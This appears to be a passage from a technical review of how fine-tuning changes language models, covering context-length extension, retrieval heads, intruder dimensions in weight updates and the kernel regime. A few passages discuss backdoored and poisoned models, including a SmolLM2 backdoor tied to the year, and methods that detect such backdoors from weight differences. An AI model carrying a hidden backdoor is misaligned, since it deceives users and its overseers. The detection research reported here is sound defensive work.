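Exceeding the trained length also impairs attention to nearby text. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained on 2,048 tokens can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900, although its training included distances of 100. This is probably because each head divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier tokens, so a few extremely high scores on distant tokens leave almost none for the rest. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes the same problem geometrically. Queries and keys normally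 form separate clusters, but beyond the trained length they can move closer together than they did in training, which produces high scores between unrelated tokens.

A behaviour can therefore be completely absent even though its mechanism is intact, because the mechanism receives inputs outside its range. This makes failure weak evidence that the mechanism is missing. Adding solved examples to the prompt can't elicit the behaviour, since they only make the text longer. A better test is to change the position signal without changing the weights.

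### Fitting long texts into the known range

Position interpolation, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, does this by treating position $p$ as position

$$p' = p\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

where $L$ is the trained length and $L'$ the new one. If $L$ is 2,048 and $L'$ is 8,192, position 8,000 becomes position 2,000, and no angle exceeds those seen in training. Before any further training, this brought LLaMA's perplexity at 8,192 tokens down from over 1,000 to 16.1. After 200 training steps it was 7.12, slightly better than the original model's score at 2,048.

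Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on long texts without rescaling the positions. After 10,000 steps, its effective window had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, the window reached 32,768 tokens after 200 steps, or about 0.8 billion tokens of training. They measured the window by hiding a five-digit number in filler text and counted a distance as usable if the model found the number at least 20% of the time, so the model could fail most of the time at a distance that counted as usable. The comparison is still good evidence that the position signal was the main obstacle.

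Interpolation also slows the fast pairs, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Raising the base mostly avoids this, because pair 0 still turns by one radian per token and the slowest pairs slow down the most. With a base of 1,000,000, the slowest pair in the Llama 2 example takes about five million tokens to complete a turn. Liu and colleagues' formula then predicts a limit of about 129,000 tokens. They extended Llama 2 beyond 100,000 tokens by fine-tuning it with this base on texts of only 4,096 tokens, though they judged success mainly by perplexity.

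YaRN (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) adjusts each pair's speed according to how many turns the pair completed in training. For Llama models, pairs that completed more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that completed less than one slow down by the full factor $L'/L$, and those in between slow down by less. In the worked example, these groups contain 21, 18 and 25 pairs. YaRN also sharpens attention slightly as the window grows. Extending Llama 2 to about 64,000 tokens took 400 steps, or roughly 1.7 billion tokens, less than about 0.1% of its pretraining data.

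Developers now train on far more tokens to extend the context length. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports training on 150 billion tokens, a fifth of them in long sequences, to go from a context of 4,000 tokens to 32,000, then using YaRN to reach 128,000. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a series of models extended from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens in steps, with a higher base at each step and far fewer training tokens in the longest stages than in the first. These token counts are hard to compare with the early ones because developers also use the same training to teach reasoning and lower the learning rate.

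### Heads that copy from far back

A long context window is useful only if the model can find things in it. The standard check is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They credited a head with copying a token if its strongest attention fell on that token in the needle just as the model wrote the same token. A head's retrieval score is

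$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied. Heads that score above 0.1 count as retrieval heads, and they made up about 3% to 6% of heads in every model tested.

When the researchers disabled the 50 strongest retrieval heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. One model then answered a question about San Francisco fluently but suggested going to the beach, when the answer in the needle was to eat a sandwich in a park.

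Wu and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B, which handles 4,096 tokens, with a version further trained to handle 80,000. Across all heads, retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between base models and their descendants, but below 0.1 between model families. The comparison between families is a useful control because roughly half or more of the heads in any model score zero, and shared zeros could have inflated the correlation within families. The extended Llama therefore seems to retrieve with heads that its base model already had.

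*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) connects these heads to the slow rotary pairs. Disabling the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 0%, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram then zeroed the slowest 32 of the 128 dimensions in only the retrieval heads, and accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 98% when 32 random dimensions were zeroed. Retrieval thus depends most on the part of the position signal that first leaves the range seen in training, which explains how a working retrieval head could fail completely on a longer text.

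Which heads are identified as retrieval heads depends partly on the detector. Two scoring methods overlapped on only 22% of Qwen's retrieval heads and 47% of OLMo's. This is less of a problem for comparisons before and after context extension that use the same detector both times.

Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, argue from the amount of training instead. Earlier work had trained models on some 400 billion tokens to give them long-context ability. Fu and colleagues hypothesised that pretraining had already supplied most of this ability, and found that Llama 2 could retrieve from anywhere in 128,000 tokens after training on 0.5 to 5 billion. At 80,000 tokens per sequence, that is about 6,000 to 60,000 sequences. This is small next to pretraining, but it may be enough to build a new mechanism, as Dango's English lessons suggest,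 so the comparison of heads is stronger evidence.

### What changes in the heads during extension

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked retrieval heads through a much larger run. They extended the context length of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion weights, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on 200 billion tokens. Of the 30 strongest retrieval heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens. Between later checkpoints, 28 or 29 of the top 30 stayed there. Retrieval scores and the number of heads above the threshold both rose.

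Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely fixes which heads perform retrieval and that extending the context amplifies those heads. However, their figures compare each checkpoint only with the previous one. If every replacement removed a different original head, only 17 of the original 30 would remain at the end. The true number is probably higher, since heads near the cut-off may leave and return. Comparing the first and last checkpoints directly would give the exact number. The model was also already able to handle 32,000 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about a first extension.

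Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) studied a first extension, from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens, in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They pretrained 0.6-billion-weight models with either many narrow attention heads or fewer wide ones. The table gives the number of retrieval heads, averaged over three runs.

| Size of each head | Before extension | After extension | In both |
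|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Extending the context length preserved nearly every retrieval head. The model with narrow heads also gained three, which the extension may have constructed. They may instead have scored just below the 0.1 threshold beforehand, and their earlier scores would help distinguish these possibilities.

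Tokui and colleagues then repeated the extension with the attention layers' weight matrices frozen. They compared the results with those of the pretrained models, with attention scores rescaled for long texts but no further training. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks scored from 0 to 100, training with frozen attention added nothing for the narrowest heads and 7.4 points for the widest. Training the attention weights as well added about another 2 points in each case. With wide heads, most of the gain came from changes elsewhere, such as in the MLP layers, which altered the inputs to the old heads. These averages include texts of 4,096 tokens, which the models could already process, so they don't measure only the ability to use longer texts.

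*PRISM* (2026) reports that, in one model, training attention alone restored long-context ability nearly as well as training all the weights. Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion weights, had lost most of this ability during further training on short texts. A thousand training steps on long texts raised its RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 6.5 to 36.3 when only attention was trained, and to 38.4 when all the weights were. But the model had handled long texts before, so the training may have restored old settings that a model being extended for the first time would have to learn.

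### Familiar angles, failed retrieval

Retrieval tests complicate the conclusion, suggested by the interpolation results, that bringing the angles back into range restores the mechanism. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) applied YaRN to a model without further training and tested it on texts up to twice the trained length. Perplexity stayed level, but the model could not retrieve a needle from far back in the text. It performed much like a model that sees only the most recent part of the text, cut to the trained length.

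Perplexity hides this failure because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), interpolation lowered Llama-2-7B's overall perplexity on arithmetic at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to 15.4. On the answer digits alone, perplexity was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing among ten digits would give. Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction. *HE-SNR* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity got worse early in its extension to 128,000 tokens while its performance on programming tasks improved.

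Gelberg and colleagues argue that rescaling can't avoid the problem. To keep the slow pairs in range, any method must slow them by at least the factor by which the text grows, and heads that match tokens by content rely on these pairs. In the Llama 2 example, pair 46 turns by 229 degrees over 3,000 tokens, but by only 29 degrees after interpolation to eight times the length. During pretraining, that smaller angle corresponded to a distance of 375 tokens. Further training could therefore be retuning old heads to a changed scale, which is closer to reuse than to construction.

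Unseen angles explain only part of the difficulty. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) compares two ways of extending Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens. Both keep every angle within the range seen in training, but one still leaves the model retrieving poorly at that length. The paper also disputes the value of very small bases. Liu and colleagues had reported that a base of 500, which lets every pair complete a turn in training, gives Llama 2 a context of almost a million tokens. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* finds that such a model keeps a stable perplexity but retrieves poorly, even after training on 32,000-token sequences, because its heads can't distinguish relevant from irrelevant tokens at long distances.

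The type of failure also varies with the task. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) found, across 49 combinations of task and setting, that retrieval mostly suffers when attention can't distinguish nearby positions, and reasoning when a change of distance reverses which of two tokens gets more attention. A single repair to the position signal may therefore not fix both problems.

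### Removing the position signal

The best candidate for a newly constructed mechanism in this area comes from removing the rotary encoding. Gelberg and colleagues pretrained a model with half a billion weights on 14 billion tokens, removed the encoding from every layer, and trained the model for another 2 billion tokens at the original length. They call the method DroPE. By the end, the model predicted text as well as one that had kept the encoding.

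A transformer can still work out word order without the positional encoding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly and picks up a signal that only the first token carries, the signal has strength $1/i$ at token $i$, which reveals the position. Later layers can use this to find, for example, the previous word. The retrained model must rely on some computation like this, and gradient descent may have built it during the 2 billion tokens of retraining. But the original model had the same restriction on attention, so it could already have had a weak version. Gelberg and colleagues did not trace the circuits. Probing both models for position would show whether the original already had the information, and patching would show whether either model used it.

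One model is close to a from-scratch control. It was trained without the encoding from the start, on the same total of 16 billion tokens. The table shows success rates at twice the longest length any model was trained on.

| Model | Find one of several needles | Find needles for several questions | Find all needles for one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
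| With interpolation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a higher base | 19.4% | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| With YaRN | 0.5% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| No encoding from the start | 36.2% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Encoding removed late | 41.6% | 28.0% | 23.3% |

The model that lost its positional encoding late in training did better than the one that never had it, most clearly on tests with several questions, so pretraining with the encoding had a lasting benefit. The method also works on existing models. SmolLM, with 360 million weights, regained over 95% of its ordinary performance after training on less than 5 billion tokens, and then found 75% of needles in longer texts, compared with 48% for YaRN. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model that uses the same procedure, but that model's ability to handle long texts is so far only theoretical.

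Retrieval rates of 23% to 42% are low, but the retraining used no text longer than the original window. The models therefore can't have learned to retrieve at twice that length by training on longer texts, whatever the retraining changed in how they represent order.

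## Traces of new structure in the weights

Nobody has traced the circuits in most of the cases described above, including the models retrained without a position signal. Comparing weights is easier, because developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Anyone can subtract one set from the other and look for structure in the difference. Researchers have found directions in some fine-tuned weights that resemble nothing in the original weights. These directions could be traces of new mechanisms, but fine-tuning can also produce them without building a new mechanism.

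### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, ranked by strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i^\top x)\, u_i$$

Each piece measures how much of the input $x$ lies along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and writes it along the output direction $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. The matrix's rank is the number of pieces with non-zero strength.

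Fine-tuning adds an update $\Delta W$ to the matrix. The update can make an old piece stronger or weaker, or connect an old input direction to a different old output direction. It can also bring in a direction that resembles none of the old ones, which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call an intruder dimension. They take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix and compare each one, $y_j$, with every original output direction. It counts as an intruder if

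$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, u_i)| < \epsilon$$

The cosine's absolute value is 1 for directions along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. The researchers tried a range of thresholds $\epsilon$, including 0.5.

An intruder is new only in a limited sense. The pretrained model's output directions for a square matrix span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of them in which none dominates. In $n$ dimensions, its cosine with the closest of these directions is always at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

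### A worked example

Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its input and output directions are the four coordinate axes. Now let $a = (1,1,1,1)/2$ and add $\theta\, a a^\top$, which for $\theta = 20$ adds 5 to every entry. The new strengths $\lambda$ are the solutions of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda - d_i} = \frac{1}{\theta}$$

where $d_i$ are the old strengths, and the $i$-th coordinate of each new direction is proportional to $a_i/(\lambda - d_i)$. The largest solution for $\theta = 20$ is 22.56. The table shows the resulting direction and three alternatives. The threshold is 0.6, because in four dimensions the cosine can't fall below 0.5.

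| Update | Strongest output direction afterwards | Cosine with closest old direction | Intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20\,aa^\top$ | (0.54, 0.51, 0.49, 0.46) | 0.54 | Yes |
| $aa^\top$ | (0.95, 0.27, 0.15, 0.11) | 0.95 | No |
| 20 added to the last diagonal entry | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | No |
| 20 added in the bottom left corner | (0.20, 0, 0, 0.98) | 0.98 | No |

Adding 20 to the last diagonal entry changes the matrix by exactly as much as $20\,aa^\top$ does, but it creates no intruder because it only moves an old direction from last place to first. The strength of the update also matters. In the second row, $aa^\top$, which is a twentieth as strong, leaves the old top direction almost in place.

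The last row is the hardest case for anyone looking for new mechanisms. The original matrix had no connection from the first input axis to the last output axis, and this update creates a strong one. The imaginary multiplier needed a similar connection when its adder could not read the digit products. The intruder test misses the update because both directions were already present in the original matrix.

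### Where intruders appear

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in models fine-tuned with LoRA, including LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the ten strongest directions. The difference was less clear among weaker directions, where LoRA and full fine-tuning on code produced similar numbers of intruder dimensions.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the difference to how concentrated the update is. They use the original matrix's singular values to calculate how strong an update in a random direction must be to create an intruder. When they fully fine-tuned two models, the updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest direction typically had less than 1% of the required strength. LoRA concentrates its update in far fewer directions, so some of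 them are strong enough to create intruders.

A larger version of the worked example added artificial updates of equal size to about 24 matrices from Qwen. A concentrated update in a random direction created an intruder in every matrix. A concentrated update along one of the weaker old directions produced a new dominant direction but never an intruder. A random update spread over 16 directions had to be three times as strong before intruders appeared.

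The effect of rank is less settled. In RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at ranks up to 16 but few or none at 64. In Xie and Alanwar's runs on Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% to 91% as the rank went from 8 to 256. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, because both studies found that higher learning rates produce more intruders, and Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate as they raised the rank in RoBERTa.

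### Intruders and forgetting

Intruders are more closely linked to what a model forgets than to what it learns. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text but did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task. To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

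At low ranks, the intruders mattered more for the task. Reducing the intruders in a rank-1 RoBERTa model to a tenth of their strength lowered its accuracy by 18.7%. Some intruders therefore carry part of what the model has learned, though they are often stronger than the task needs.

Forgetting can also happen without intruders. Full fine-tuning produces almost none, yet it usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. Xie and Alanwar scaled up parts of the fine-tuning updates in Mistral, Qwen and Llama. For the same total change, layers above the intruder threshold did far more damage than layers below it in Mistral, but only about one and a half times as much in Qwen and Llama.

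A further result from Mistral makes it hard to treat the number of intruders as a measure of new mechanisms. Halving the learning rate cut the share of layers above the threshold from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. If the intruders implemented the new skill, accuracy should have fallen substantially.

### How widely updates spread

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on code with full fine-tuning, then counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the change to each weight matrix. Even after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. It was higher in MLP layers than in attention.

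A high-rank update doesn't mean training built many new things. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values. They note that a low-rank update might have worked just as well, even though full fine-tuning didn't find one.

Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The updates still had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

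Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so many small changes are lost. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to this format and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. It hardly turns those directions, while supervised fine-tuning turns them substantially. When they rotated or rearranged the weights of selected layers without changing what the network computed, the updates in those layers no longer fell in the usual places. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights influence where the changes occur, but it doesn't show whether those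 changes create new mechanisms.

### New pairings of old directions

If fine-tuning mostly reconnects old directions, as in the last row of the table, the place to look is in the pairings. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, write each update in terms of the original directions:

$$P = U^\top \Delta W\, V$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are the old output and input directions, so the entry $P_{ij}$ measures how strongly the update connects old input $j$ to old output $i$. Diagonal entries change the strength of old pairings, and off-diagonal entries create new ones. If the matrix isn't square, part of the update can also lie outside the old directions. In the worked example, new pairings make up three-quarters of the intruder update's squared size, and changes in strength make up the other quarter.

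Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part of the updates from fine-tuned models and tested the resulting models on mathematics. In 24 of the 25 cases where fine-tuning had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the intact fine-tuned model's. The exception was a small model trained to imitate a much larger one. It lost 20.3 points, and its output often got stuck in loops of second-guessing.

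The researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from recombining old directions and reaching beyond them. The test is weaker than it appears. A square matrix with 4,096 directions has 4,096 diagonal entries and almost 17 million others, so nearly any update would fall mostly off the diagonal. In most of these models, removing a random part of the same size did just as little harm.

Qi and colleagues also found no clear difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When both started from the same model under controlled conditions, their updates were nearly identical in direction and size. The contrast Zhu and colleagues describe may therefore be due as much to the training data as to the method. Qi and colleagues stress that their claims apply to single layers, since a direction that one layer did not use may already be in use elsewhere in the network.

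### Finding behaviours in the difference

Weight differences can reveal a backdoor even when the auditor has never seen its trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decompose the weight update instead of the whole fine-tuned matrix. This picks up changes that are prominent in the update but too weak to rank among the matrix's top directions. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each update to an attention or MLP output matrix, then record how closely the model's activations match them on ordinary prompts. They flag any prompt whose match falls outside the recorded range.

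Across nine backdoor setups, the method detected 93% to 100% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal ones. For models trained to forget a topic, it detected 36% to 95% of prompts about that topic. The most useful direction isn't always the strongest. In one model, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest ranked twelfth in strength in its matrix's update.

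Some of these backdoors came from full fine-tuning, which almost never produces intruders, so a new link between a trigger and a behaviour can probably form without them. Counting the intruders in those models would test this.

Other methods search for a backdoor without running the model on any prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the update's output directions into words, but it can't detect changes confined to matrices that only read from the residual stream. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger in some of those matrices, the MLP layers' input matrices, but it needs clean fine-tuned versions of the same model for comparison.

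Detecting a backdoored or poisoned model may reveal nothing about the mechanism inside it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated backdoored LoRA updates from clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise poisoned models.

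### From a direction to a mechanism

An intruder is evidence of a new mechanism only if its effect varies with the input and the new behaviour depends on that variation. A piece $\sigma u v^\top$ adds $\sigma (v^\top x)\,u$ to the output. If $v^\top x$ is about the same for every input the model receives, the piece adds nearly the same vector each time, which researchers call a steering vector.

The intruder update in the worked example adds five times the sum of the input's entries to each output. The inputs (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) all sum to 2, so the update raises each output by 10 for all three. The update does not distinguish between inputs with the same sum, but it could still change the model's behaviour by switching on an old mechanism in a later layer.

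*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to questions unlike the training examples. On one task, constant vectors extracted from LoRA updates to early layers worked as well as the full updates, though less consistently. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only constant vectors with reinforcement learning gave most of the improvement in mathematics that training all the weights did. The paper assumes, but does not show, that such vectors can only amplify what a model already has.

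Constant steering vectors seem to reproduce the gains from fine-tuning less well when a model has to learn something it lacked. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that these vectors could reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning in image and video models. When supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw six fictional people, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness. A LoRA update of the same size, whose effect can vary with the input, recovered more.

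The absence of intruders is also weak evidence that nothing new was built, because a new connection can join two old directions, and many small changes across layers can add up to a circuit. The strongest directions of an update may not correspond to individual components. In networks learning arithmetic, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) could not match the leading directions of change to particular heads or activation features, but found that they corresponded to patterns across pairs of input numbers.

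To link directions to mechanisms, researchers need a model in which they can find the new mechanism independently. The small letter-counting networks would suit this, because their pretraining can leave out the new letter. Researchers could use LoRA to teach one copy to count that letter and full fine-tuning to teach another, until both were equally accurate, then use patching to find the components responsible. They would then decompose the updates to those components and test each strong direction by removing it and, separately, by replacing its varying strength $v^\top x$ with the average over all inputs. Removing random directions of the same size would provide a baseline.

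If removing the direction ruined the counting but averaging it didn't, the direction only contributed a constant offset. If both ruined it, the counting depends on information that the direction carries, and patching could show where that information goes. Researchers should also run the same LoRA training on a letter the network can already count, changing only the answer format. If that produced just as many intruders, their number couldn't be used to tell whether fine-tuning had built anything.

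## What separates construction from reuse

Comparing weights shows where fine-tuning changed the model, but not why it built a new mechanism in one case and reused an existing one in another. Four conditions might explain the difference: whether the base model could already do the task, how much fine-tuning changed the model, what the training signal rewarded, and which parts of the mechanism already existed after pretraining.

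### Failure at the task

A base model can fail at a task even when it already has the mechanism for it, so its failure doesn't show that fine-tuning constructed a new one. LLaMA failed completely on texts twice its trained length, but rescaling the positions restored most of its performance without any training. The small networks that went from about 0% to nearly 100% on five-digit multiplication during reinforcement learning had already learned the written method beforehand.

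Fine-tuning can also construct a mechanism in a model that already performs well. The model that lost its position signal late in training predicted text well both before the change and after retraining, so comparing its performance at those two points would not reveal any new way of tracking word order. Before it had a backdoor, SmolLM2 could already write both safe and flawed code. It lacked only a link between the code and the year, and that gap would not have lowered its score on an ordinary coding test.

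### Distance and the kernel regime

The idea that construction takes large steps or long training has a precise version. Suppose training moves a network's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, and the output $f$ for an input $x$ follows a straight-line approximation:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how much a small change in each weight would change the output. In the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, these gradients stay nearly the same throughout training. The tuned model is then a linear model whose features are the pretrained model's gradients. Training can change how those features are combined but can't create new ones.

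The kernel is the product of two such lists, $K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$, and measures how alike the pretrained model treats two inputs. One step of gradient descent on a training example $x_t$ changes the output for any other input by about

$$-\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. All four conditions appear here. The learning rate and the number of steps set the distance, $\chi_t$ depends on what the model gets wrong and what the loss penalises, and $K$ reflects what pretraining supplied.

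Fine-tuning in the kernel regime can construct mechanisms as well as reuse them. In a reduced version of the imaginary multiplier, weight $a$ sets how strongly the multiplier writes a digit product $p$, and weight $b$ sets how strongly the adder reads it. The product contributes $abp$ to the answer. If the multiplier works ($a=1$) and the adder doesn't read it ($b=0$), raising $b$ to 1 adds exactly $p$, as the linear formula predicts. Training can therefore connect two existing parts without leaving the kernel regime, and that is construction if the model lacked the connection. But building both ends of a connection takes the model out of the regime. If both weights start at 0.01 and rise to 1, the linear formula predicts a contribution of about $0.02p$, when the true one is $p$.

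### When language models stay in the regime

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa with 14 language tasks and only 16 or 64 examples per answer. Each task was turned into filling a blank. For example, a film review might end with "This is" and the model would choose between "great" and "terrible". On eight of the tasks, fine-tuning consistently behaved as the kernel regime predicts. The standard was lenient, since the linear version had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

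On some tasks, predictions made with the fixed kernel came within 3 points of real fine-tuning with a prompt, but fell up to 16 points short without one. Malladi and colleagues prove that very wide networks stay in the kernel regime if the prompt makes the task a special case of something pretraining has nearly solved. But leaving the regime doesn't show that the task required it. The fixed kernel could classify news articles, yet fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser left the regime, probably because the best-scoring runs used a larger learning rate. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) likewise lists the learning rate among the factors that can decide which regime a network trains in.

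The evidence from larger models is mixed. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built linear versions of six released models and measured how far each version's predictions diverged from those of the real model, where 0 means identical.

| Tuned model | Training | Divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 79.9% |
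| Polaris-4B | reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 79.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 0.13 | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised | 12.7 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | supervised | 17.9 | 69.5% |

Klear-Reasoner kept more of its weights unchanged than DeepScaleR did, but its divergence was about 300 times as large, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of distance. The closest comparison is between Klear-Reasoner and GT-Qwen3-8B, which started from the same base model, although their training data differed. A useful baseline would be each tuned model's divergence from its own starting model, because a model that hardly changed would match almost any approximation built around its old weights.

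Developers can also keep a model in the regime by penalizing its distance from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that this penalty limits how far training can stray from its linear version. Without the penalty, their upper limit on the distance grows with both training time and the model's initial error, so a model that starts with a larger error could move farther, though it won't necessarily do so.

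How far training moves the weights does constrain what it can construct. The letter-counting networks learned a new letter at a higher learning rate and only half learned it at a lower one. But more training does not always build a new mechanism. Extending Hunyuan's context took 200 billion tokens and mostly kept the same retrieval heads from one checkpoint to the next, and the small multiplication network did no better after 60 passes through the answers than after 13. A long delay before a skill appears also does not show that the model spent that time in the kernel regime, where internal representations barely change. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examines networks that generalise long after they have fitted their training data, and finds that their internal representations were already changing before the jump.

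### What the training signal reaches

GPT-2 learned nine-digit multiplication when the written steps were gradually removed during training, but scored zero when it trained on answers alone. Both runs started from the same weights, so neither the base model's failure at the task nor the components it already had can explain the difference. Adding a loss on the calculation's running values made a similar difference in a much smaller network.

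The two-weight example shows why help with an intermediate step can matter so much. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so when $a$ and $b$ are both 0.01, the loss on the answer gives each a gradient a hundredth the size it would be if the other were 1. Changing both weights would solve the problem, but changing only one barely helps. A loss on the intermediate product itself trains $a$ at full strength, and once $a$ has grown, the ordinary loss can train $b$.

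A training signal can also be too easy to satisfy. When every string fitted the one-more-b shortcut, the letter-counting networks learned that shortcut. Similarly, once a model can recite two facts, almost no training loss remains to make it connect them.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the reinforcement learning signal by training copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different sets of mathematics problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 68.8% of a set of olympiad problems. Training only on hard problems raised this to 69.9%, while training only on easy ones lowered it to 66.4% and training on everything lowered it to 67.9%. These differences are small, but the result was clearer on problems the starting model had never solved, where success kept rising as training on only hard problems continued. The starting model may have missed some of those problems by chance, but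 the copy trained on everything improved much less on them.

Over 2,048 steps of training on hard problems, the model also got worse at easier ones, and its linear approximation began to lose accuracy. The training signal and the distance from the pretrained model changed together, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects.

The training signal doesn't have to target the missing step directly. Networks that saw spaces between the digits, for example, learned to multiply from answers alone. A clear signal also often leads to reuse, as when preference training taught a model to follow its prompt using attention heads it already had. Pretraining determines whether a mechanism is missing, and if it is, the signal determines whether the model can learn it.

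### The parts that pretraining supplied

The claim that fine-tuning builds whatever pretraining left out is close to a tautology on its own. Researchers can test it if they first measure which parts the pretrained model already has. Mehri and Schütze, for example, probed for a relation such as a city's continent, then predicted how well new facts tied to that relation would generalise.

The kernel offers a more general measure. If $y$ is the list of right answers to a set of inputs, the kernel's alignment with the task is

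$$A = \frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|\,\|y\|^2}$$

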